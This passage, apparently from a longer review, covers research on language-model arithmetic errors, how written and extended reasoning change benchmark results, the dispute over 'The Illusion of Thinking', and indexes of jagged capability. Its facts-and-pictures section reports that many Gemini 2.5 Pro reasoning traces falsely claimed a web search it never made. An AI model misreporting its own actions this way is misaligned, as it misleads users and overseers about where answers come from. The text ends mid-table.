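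Earlier models also had trouble with carries. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested small models on 20-digit sums, longer than those in their training. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, at least two of them in a row. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, most often the first or second.

#### How close a sum is to carrying

Wen, Zhu and colleagues give a more detailed account of carry errors in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes one digit per token, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. They suggest that the model has a continuous estimate of how strongly the columns to the right push towards a carry, rather than representing the carry as simply present or absent.

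They call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. If the columns to the right of a given position add up to r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

and the true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the thousands column of 4,527 + 5,472, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the carry is 0. For 4,527 + 5,473, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000, so the carry is 1. An exact calculation tells these apart easily, but a slightly noisy estimate can't.

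Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The two terms cover a missed carry and an unneeded one. The formula predicts many errors when Φ is near a whole number and very few when it is near a half. The errors they observed followed this pattern, with σ at about 0.05, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

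With this value of σ, the formula gives a 49% chance of a wrong carry into the thousands column of 4,527 + 5,472. For 4,527 + 5,112, Φ is 0.639, more than seven standard deviations away from 1, so the chance of an error is practically zero. (The value of σ comes from one model on a harder task, so these percentages only illustrate how the formula works.)

Wen and colleagues also tested whether this estimate determines the output. They shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with larger carries, and the digit it wrote went up by one. Sums near the boundary needed a smaller shift.

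When the model wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often still recover the right one. They trained two simple programs to read the model's final layer, one for the sum of the current column and the other to estimate the carry potential. They replaced the model's digit when it did not match these readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, while asking the model again lowered it to 79.9%.

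Combining the reading of the column sum with the true carry gave 96.0% correct digits, while combining the true column sum with the estimated carry gave only 90.5%. The model was therefore better at adding the digits in a column than at working out what to carry into it.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested six models on much longer sums, asking each to add 100 pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 pairs in all. Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. GPT-5 seems to have done best by a wide margin, with accuracy staying at roughly 70% or more even for the longest numbers.

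Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers. The first is misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns. For example, if the model misaligns 4,527 + 5,472 by one place, it adds as if the problem were 45,270 + 5,472 and begins its answer with the digits of 50,742. The second is failing to carry correctly.

| Model | Digits per token | Typical misalignment | Errors due to misalignment or carrying |
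|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 3 places | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | Either direction | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 3 places | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 place | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 place | – |

(Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes for Claude and Gemini, partly from the number of tokens that the companies' own tools counted in numbers of different lengths.)

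All the models except GPT-5 nearly always treated the first number as if it were longer than the second. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people usually write the longer number first. The models' training text would then contain many sums in that form.

The size of the misalignment often matched the size of a token. If a model skips a three-digit token, everything after it is off by three places. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. When digits are left over, the tokens don't line up with the groups that commas mark. For example, 1,234,567 is split into 123, 456 and 7, so the first token stands for 1,230,000.

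The results don't support simply using one token per digit, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall. The most common misalignment occurred roughly 2,000 times in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and fewer than 100 times in GPT-5's. Bie and colleagues think that longer tokens may help models keep numbers aligned, because there are fewer to track, and that tokens of mixed lengths may undo some of this benefit. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

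#### Borderline carries

The most common carrying mistakes occurred next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. With 9, the models sometimes carried when they shouldn't have, and with 10 they sometimes failed to carry. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in a small model. These errors usually changed only a digit or so, whereas a misalignment could ruin the whole answer.

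Bie and colleagues describe borderline carries with a simple formula. Suppose that a model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. If a sum contains n of them, the chance that the model gets them all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About one column in five is borderline, so two 20-digit numbers have about four such columns, and two 75-digit numbers have about 15. If p is 0.02, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, for the shorter sum and 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, for the longer one. An error rate that would be hard to notice in everyday sums therefore makes about a quarter of the 75-digit sums wrong.

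To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 borderline carries and chose p to match each model's overall error rate. They checked whether the first error came where the formula predicts. It often did, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. But several models made fewer mistakes at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts, perhaps because few columns remain to its right.

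These results can't show how much the reasoning mode matters for addition. The prompt asked for just the answer, but Bie and colleagues did not state the reasoning settings. Their ICLR 2026 abstract is the same as the original and doesn't mention the settings either.

GPT-5 may well have been reasoning. When Kreitner and colleagues tested it at minimal effort, it got nearly a quarter of additions wrong, even though the numbers had at most 15 significant digits. It would be surprising if the same configuration got 70% or more of 100-digit sums right, though the comparison is rough because Kreitner and colleagues also used decimals. If some of the models reasoned and others didn't, the differences between them are partly due to their settings.

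### Why products are harder

A rough estimate is often enough to get the first digit of a product. For example, 47 × 36 is close to 50 × 35 = 1,750, which has the same first digit as the exact answer, 1,692. The estimate doesn't help with the last digit, which comes from 7 × 6 = 42. That calculation is easy for a person, but the model has to use exactly those two digits and ignore everything else.

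*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reports that the models tested could often give the first digit of a long product but did poorly on the last, although the last digit takes just one single-digit multiplication. The models did better on the last digit when they were given the correct earlier digits.

Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, from 1 × 1 digit to 3 × 4 digits, and limited each reply to ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were only 1.1% off on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model had apparently worked out part of the information about the digit and lost the rest, as one would expect from separate rules for size and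 remainders. A smaller Qwen model showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the models from Meta and Google didn't show it, so it is not a general property of language models.

They also tested whether the carry potential could predict errors in products and found that the best-fitting curve did worse than a flat line. Accuracy still fell as more columns carried, but a product involves many more intermediate results than a sum and much larger carries. The carry is never more than 1 when two numbers are added, while the carry out of the tens column in 99 × 99 is 17.

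The product 4,827 × 3,916 = 18,902,532 requires 16 single-digit multiplications. The table groups them by column, from right to left, and each column's total includes the carry from the previous one.

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 2×6, 7×1 | 19 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 8×6, 2×1, 7×9 | 113 | 2 | 115 | 5 |
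| Thousands | 4×6, 8×1, 2×9, 7×3 | 71 | 11 | 82 | 2 |
| Ten thousands | 4×1, 8×9, 2×3 | 82 | 8 | 90 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×9, 8×3 | 60 | 9 | 69 | 9 |
| Millions | 4×3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Ten millions | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the 16 products is in the multiplication table that children memorise, but combining them is difficult. The thousands digit depends directly on four products and, through the carry of 11, on the six products to its right. The middle digits are the hardest to estimate, because knowing the rough size of the answer isn't enough to determine them and they depend on more than just a few digits of the inputs. A model that answers at once must do all of this in the passes that write the answer's eight digits.

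### What written steps add

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Qwen3-4B has 36, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or a product of two ten-digit numbers. The model can do many calculations in parallel within a pass, but a calculation that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can do in one pass.

Written steps remove this limit because the model can use a written result in the first layer of a later pass. After 100 written tokens, a result may have gone through the 36 layers up to 100 times in a row. The filler text that slightly improved Claude Opus 4.5's score on word problems can't remove the limit, because it contains no results to build on.

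For 4,827 × 3,916, a model might write:

- 4,827 × 6 = 28,962
- 4,827 × 10 = 48,270
- 4,827 × 900 = 4,344,300
- 4,827 × 3,000 = 14,481,000

The model could then add these four numbers one at a time. Each line is much easier to compute than the whole product. It can also write the column totals from right to left, as in the table above, and give the final answer only when it has all the digits.

Writing a carry down also makes it exact. Inside a pass, Φ = 0.999 and Φ = 1.000 are nearly the same, but once the text contains "carry 1", later passes have a definite token to work with. If the model writes the wrong carry, later passes will build on the mistake.

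#### What theorists have proved

Theorists have studied how much written steps add by comparing models with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that anything a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do in a single pass can also be done by a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is, although its width may grow. The proof assumes that the model stores its internal numbers with limited precision that grows only very slowly with input length.

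Most computer scientists believe that some problems are impossible for circuits of this kind, though nobody has proved it. One example is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, each applied to the result of the one before. If they are right, no transformer can solve such a problem for inputs of every length without written steps.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal then showed that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of steps, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve the problem of the five objects. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an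 ordinary computer can solve in what theorists call polynomial time, which includes nearly all everyday computing. These results assume a small change to how standard transformers rescale their internal numbers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They assumed even less precision, with a small, fixed number of digits regardless of input length, and an internal state that widens slowly as inputs get longer. With T written steps, such a model can do any calculation that a circuit with T gates can do, because it can work out one gate at a time, write down the result and refer back to it later. They also trained small transformers on problems that have to be solved in sequence, and shallow ones became far more accurate when they wrote out the steps.

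These theorems explain why written steps help in general, but not why models fail at 4,827 × 3,916. They concern inputs of unlimited length, and a transformer with enough layers and neurons could in principle handle all four-digit products in one pass. Multiplication also doesn't have to be done in sequence. The 16 digit products don't depend on one another, and fixed-depth circuits of the type in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof can multiply numbers of any length. Under the stricter precision limit in Li and colleagues' work, one pass isn't enough to multiply arbitrarily long numbers, although it may be enough to add them.

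The theorems also establish only that a suitable set of internal weights exists. Whether training would ever find those weights is a separate question.

### A limit of capacity or of training

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can add reliably in a single pass, which suggests that single-pass addition is not beyond the capacity of language models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes small transformers that add with more than 99.99% accuracy. An earlier single-layer model by Quirke and Barez failed on rare cases such as 77,778 + 22,222 = 100,000, where a carry runs through the whole number. More layers and suitable training were enough to fix this. Bie and colleagues also point out that the design of today's models allows exact addition, and conclude that the models haven't learned a reliable way to do it.

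Multiplication is a harder test. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers with no written steps. With standard training, which rewards only the digits of the answer, accuracy stayed below 1%. Models with 12 layers did no better than models with two, so a lack of layers doesn't seem to have been the problem.

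The models learned to predict some of the digits correctly, mainly those at the two ends of the answer. They got stuck on the middle digits, which depend on the most products. Small improvements to the rules they had already learned were apparently not enough to produce a method that combined all the products.

Bai and colleagues then added one training objective to a two-layer model. As the model produced each digit, its internal state also had to contain the running total for that column. For 4,827 × 3,916, these totals are 42, 23, 115, 82 and so on in the table above. The model then got 99% of the products right without writing any steps. Another two-layer model had stayed below 1% without this objective, so two layers already provided enough capacity.

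The researchers also examined a two-layer model that had learned to multiply through different training. Its training examples included the written steps at first, and the researchers gradually removed these until the model gave only the answer. The model computed the products of pairs of digits, stored them at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them as needed. The models with standard training had not developed this ability.

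Standard training may leave models relying on partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of the model Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found that its arithmetic rules appeared early and accumulated gradually. They found no sign that a better method ever replaced these rules. They suggest that models may come to rely too heavily on the simple strategies they learn first.

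A very small model that Kreitner and colleagues trained on arithmetic with a special number encoding also multiplied accurately in a single pass. These experiments are good evidence that training is the main obstacle for numbers of ordinary length. They don't prove that a large general-purpose model would respond the same way, because the small models learned little besides arithmetic. For much longer numbers, capacity must eventually become a limit too, since a model of fixed size can hold only so many intermediate results.

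Bai and colleagues' solution also depended on already knowing which intermediate results the model needed. Developers could add an objective like this for multiplication, but every other kind of calculation would need a different one, and for many tasks nobody knows in advance which intermediate results are useful. A model that writes its steps can choose them as it goes.

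## Where else extended reasoning changes results

Besides arithmetic, extended reasoning greatly improves results in mathematics, planning and word puzzles, where a solution also takes many dependent steps that a model can write down. It helps much less with recalling facts and with most questions about pictures, and it makes some models slightly worse at following instructions. Models fail on long enough puzzles with or without it, although researchers dispute what those failures mean.

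### Evidence from written steps

Much of this pattern already held for models without a reasoning mode. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied where writing out steps beats answering immediately. They searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of the two in 110 papers.

On average, written steps raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. Across these three groups, the average rose from 45.5 to 56.9. For all other tasks, it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count this smaller gain as a success, because written steps require more computation.

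Published papers may favour tasks where a method works, so the researchers also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions themselves and found the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on a set of grade-school word problems, while questions about common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

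Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Writing out the steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and outside software did that part even better.

### Harder tasks

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compares four ordinary models, which could write out their steps, with five models trained for extended reasoning. The differences in their results therefore reflect what extended reasoning adds to written steps, along with anything else that differs between the models. The table gives the average percentage correct over five runs for two OpenAI models.

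| Task | GPT-4o (ordinary) | o1 (extended reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding true/false values that meet a list of logical conditions | 13.0 | 88.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 7.3 | 73.3 |
| Finding a meeting time that suits everyone | 27.9 | 86.1 |
| Finding the shortest route through a set of points | 10.2 | 45.8 |
| Questions about a maze | 45.1 | 80.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 48.1 | 76.7 |
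| Working out where objects are from a description | 66.4 | 83.8 |

The gains were largest for the logical conditions and the competition problems, and smallest for the positions of objects. On that last task, the ordinary model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.2%, slightly above DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The reasoning models had different strengths. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at logical conditions, with 96.1%, but got only 62.0% of the meeting times right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.8% on logical conditions and 88.5% on meeting times.

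Extended reasoning helped less as problems became harder. The route problems had eight levels of difficulty, and from about level six the models' reasoning stopped getting longer while their accuracy kept falling. Giving GPT-4o many attempts, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, raised its score from 42% to 95% on easy routes but made little difference on hard ones.

One of the study's comparisons is weaker than it looks because random guessing would do about as well as GPT-4o. On the science questions, GPT-4o got at least one of five attempts right 74.2% of the time, close to the best reasoning model's average of 77.7%. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model could nearly catch up if it learned to pick the best of its own answers. But each question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time.

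### One model in both modes

Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning removes most other differences. In *FlagEval Findings Report*, Qin, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this with newly collected questions, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and ran each question four times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task (number of questions) | Claude Sonnet 4, off → on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | DeepSeek V3.1, off → on | GPT-5, minimal → high |
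|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 16 words into four groups (31) | 34.7 → 53.2 | 20.2 → 24.2 | 45.2 → 59.7 | 8.1 → 94.4 |
| Wordplay puzzles (about 20) | 47.5 → 51.2 | 8.8 → 46.2 | 33.8 → 55.0 | 7.5 → 72.5 |
| Deciphering coded messages (19) | 47.4 → 63.2 | 31.6 → 48.7 | 51.3 → 59.2 | 50.0 → 89.5 |
| College course questions (41) | 46.3 → 62.8 | 54.3 → 54.9 | 51.8 → 57.3 | 40.9 → 75.6 |
| Programming contests (36) | 18.4 → 21.3 | 39.7 → 33.1 | 19.1 → 35.3 | 41.9 → 74.3 |
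| Obscure facts (39) | 71.8 → 68.6 | 58.3 → 63.5 | 67.9 → 71.2 | 74.4 → 84.0 |
| Questions about pictures (281) | 35.6 → 38.3 | 46.1 → 50.6 | – | 41.8 → 60.0 |
| Following instructions (57) | 75.0 → 70.6 | 62.7 → 75.9 | 68.9 → 70.2 | 70.2 → 88.6 |
| Instructions over a conversation (63) | 93.3 → 93.7 | 92.1 → 88.5 | 91.7 → 91.3 | 90.9 → 93.7 |

GPT-5's gains are by far the largest, and almost all of the improvement came between minimal and low effort. On the word-sorting puzzles, it scored 8.1% at minimal effort, 88.7% at low, 93.5% at medium and 94.4% at high. Qin and colleagues suspect that requests at minimal effort went to a different and probably smaller model. If so, the GPT-5 column partly reflects a difference between two models, and the other three columns are better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

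Those three columns may understate the effect, because many models with reasoning switched off still worked through the wordplay puzzles at length in their visible replies instead of answering immediately.

The samples are also small, and formatting can distort the scores. GPT-5 mini got 68.4% of the programming problems right at low effort, 25.7% at medium and 75.7% at high. The drop at medium effort is unlikely to reflect weaker programming skill. It may be due to formatting, because the tests marked a program wrong if it expected its input in a different format from the one specified, even when its logic was correct.

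### Facts and pictures

Reasoning made little difference to how many facts most models got right. A model can't work out a fact it has not learned, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League, which was one of the questions.

Extended reasoning did change how often some models declined to answer. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 14.7% of the questions instead of 7.7%, so it gave fewer wrong answers (16.7% instead of 20.5%), though it also gave slightly fewer correct ones. That is arguably an improvement for a user who can look things up.

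More effort had the opposite effect on GPT-5 mini. At low effort it declined about a third of the questions and got only 7.1% wrong. At high effort it declined 9.0% and got 26.3% wrong, while its correct answers rose only from 60.3% to 64.7%. It gave wrong answers to most of the questions it no longer declined. A model's reasoning can also include false claims about where an answer came from. About 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces on these questions included a claim that it had searched the web, although it had no search tool.

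The effect of extended reasoning on picture questions depended on what the model had to do after reading the picture. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 58.1% to 68.2% on college questions with a diagram or sketch, and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 50.0% to 66.7% at explaining memes. Both models scored slightly lower with reasoning on when asked where things are in a scene, though the differences are within the variation between runs. Qin and colleagues found that long reasoning sometimes made a misreading worse, because the model kept repeating its first guess about what the picture showed.

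### Following instructions

Claude Sonnet 4's score for following instructions fell by 4.4 points with reasoning on, which amounts to two or three of the 57 prompts. The prompts set conditions that software can check, such as a minimum of 300 words or quotation marks around the whole reply. On the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 13.2 points and GPT-5 gained 18.4, so the loss doesn't occur in every model.

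Results were similarly mixed in conversations where the user set conditions in the first message and the model had to keep to them later. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.6 points lower with reasoning on, while Claude's score barely changed. Qin and colleagues read the reasoning of some open models and found that the models often restated the conditions correctly there, then broke them in the reply.

Formatting also explains at least some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop in programming performance with reasoning on, since some of its programs expected the wrong input format. A model can get better at solving a problem but worse at presenting the solution as requested, and an automatic test may record only the decline in presentation.

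### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that extended reasoning has severe limits is Apple's June 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It tested models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

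Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3, on puzzles of different sizes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, extended reasoning had a clear advantage. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

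Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help, much as explaining the rules of addition had not helped models add.

#### Objections

Lawsen (2025) replied that month with three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, the largest Hanoi puzzles need more output than the models can produce. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the moves for at most 12 or 13 disks, and a solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000. Second, some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the test marked the models as failing them. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, their accuracy was very high.

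Both objections to the test itself were right, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But these objections do not explain the main result. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limit, and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, which looks like a mistake rather than a decision to stop.

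The program is weaker evidence than it seems, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. It shows that a model can reproduce the method, but the original test was whether a model could carry it out. Lawsen also ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

Small errors that add up over a long solution are another possible cause, but the error rate per move seems to have risen as the puzzle grew. If the rate were constant, a first mistake at around move 40 would suggest about one error per 40 moves, and a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time.

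#### Later tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers can't have been the whole problem.

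Their results for River Crossing were very different from Apple's. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take around 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, even at the size where the models Apple tested had mostly failed. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and part of the reported collapse was specific to the models Apple tested.

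Newer models have not removed the limit altogether. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models such as GPT-5 Pro, and again reports that models start to fail as puzzles become more complex.

Tools can prevent accuracy from collapsing as problems get longer, at least on some tasks. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models a hidden logical formula to reconstruct one term at a time. At each step, the model received all the correct earlier terms and had to cancel out their effects to find the next one. Earlier mistakes therefore couldn't add up, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of terms grew, unless the models could write and run code.

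Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to assess their understanding. This is a reasonable way to study what a model does by itself, but it does not show what the model can do with a computer, which may be far more.

### How the setting changes a capability profile

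The paired results show that extended reasoning often raises scores by different amounts on different tasks, so a test with reasoning off may not show which tasks a model is relatively good at with reasoning on. At minimal effort, GPT-5 scored 66 points higher on recalling obscure facts than on sorting words into groups. At high effort, it scored 10 points lower on recall than on sorting, which had gone from one of its two weakest tasks in the table to its strongest.

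The possible switch to another model may explain part of that reversal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also shows a smaller one. Its wordplay score was far below its programming score with reasoning off and well above it with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, but worse with it on.

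Newer models remain very uneven when they can't write out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), Redwood Research's study of models working under that restriction, also includes six sets of puzzles and similar problems. GPT-5.5 got 99% right on one set and none on another. On a third set, GPT-5.5 got 31% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got none, even though Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.5 or within a percentage point of it on the other five.

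## How to define and measure an uneven capability profile

A model has an uneven capability profile if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. Researchers have proposed ways to express this unevenness as a single number, but the number depends on the tasks they choose, the people they compare the model with and whether the model may reason first. It also doesn't show which tasks the model fails. Other studies find that one general factor explains much of the difference between models. This is compatible with unevenness, because models can all be uneven in much the same way.

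### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the idea of uneven AI capabilities to Hans Moravec. In 1988 he observed that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. High-level reasoning took much less computation than low-level perception.

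Arithmetic was once an obvious strength of computers, but it became a weakness with language models. Morris and colleagues cite the 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI that did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do, and it is jagged because two tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides. The boundary was not obvious even to these highly skilled workers. AI improved their work on some realistic tasks, but when they used it on a task outside the frontier, their performance dropped by an average of 19 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan.

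Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. According to *Phrase*, a post on a linguistics mailing list, he introduced "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 and was probably inspired by the consultants study. He meant that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems and still fail at very simple ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

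These failures are surprising mainly because we judge AI by what we expect from people. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, points out that a person's skill at one task can often predict their skill at similar tasks, but that this doesn't hold for AI.

### Unevenness, unreliability and sensitivity to wording

People often use "jagged" for different problems that need different tests. A model is uneven if it does well on one kind of task and badly on another. It is unreliable if it gets the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. It is sensitive to wording if rephrasing a question without altering its meaning changes the model's chance of success.

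Suppose a model scores 50% on ten sums. It may get the same five right every time, get each sum right half the time, or get all ten right when each is written on one line and all ten wrong when line breaks split them up. The average is the same in all three cases, so to distinguish them a tester has to repeat each question and also vary how it is written.

GPT-5's chat model was both unreliable and sensitive to wording when solving 5.9 = x + 5.11. It answered correctly only some of the time, and changing just the line breaks in the prompt changed how often it did.

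Unevenness and sensitivity to wording can be hard to tell apart in practice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. If both prompts pose the same problem, the model is sensitive to wording. If the problems differ in a way that the user doesn't notice but that affects the model's performance, the model is uneven on a very small scale. The change from 5.90 − 5.11 to 5.9 − 5.11 could count as either.

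A profile can also change shape when the conditions change. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes measuring this by correlating a model's scores in one condition with its scores in another. The correlation is 1 if the tasks keep their order and relative spacing, and close to 0 if the scores in one condition don't help predict the scores in the other.

Qin and colleagues tested models on nine tasks with reasoning off and on. Across those tasks, the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4's scores in the two settings is about 0.93. For GPT-5, the correlation between minimal and high effort is about 0.32. A test with reasoning off was therefore a good guide to the shape of Claude's profile with reasoning on, but a poor guide to GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have switched to another model at minimal effort, which could explain part of the difference. The correlation compares only the shapes of the profiles,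 so it would be 1 even if turning reasoning off halved every score.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure unevenness, partly to aid AI safety. Nobody is equally good at everything, so they call a model jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the average for a group of people.

For each task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, the human average μᵢ and the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how much people differ from one another. The model's z-score is

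zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Some models outperform people by so much on some tasks that a single result could dominate the calculation, so Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3. With a limit of 3, scores above 3 count as 3 and scores below −3 count as −3. The full set of clipped z-scores is the jaggedness profile.

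The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these z-scores. If there are N tasks and z̄ is the mean of the z-scores, then

J = √[((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N].

J is 0 if the model has the same z-score on every task, however far that is above or below people. If z-scores are limited to between −3 and 3, J is at most 3, which happens when half the z-scores are 3 and the other half are −3.

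Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
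| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Mean z-score | – | – | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | – | – | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro, it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, but its gain was much larger on the visual puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

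Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the method, not to report findings about Gemini. They don't endorse the two tests, and they leave measuring real models to later research.

### What the index leaves out

J can't tell a deep weakness from a great strength. Suppose we add multiplication as a third task for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a z-score of −2 when the model must answer immediately and 3 when it may reason first. (These two values are made up.)

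| Tasks | Mean z-score | J | Lowest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and visual puzzles | 0.49 | 1.50 | −1.02 |
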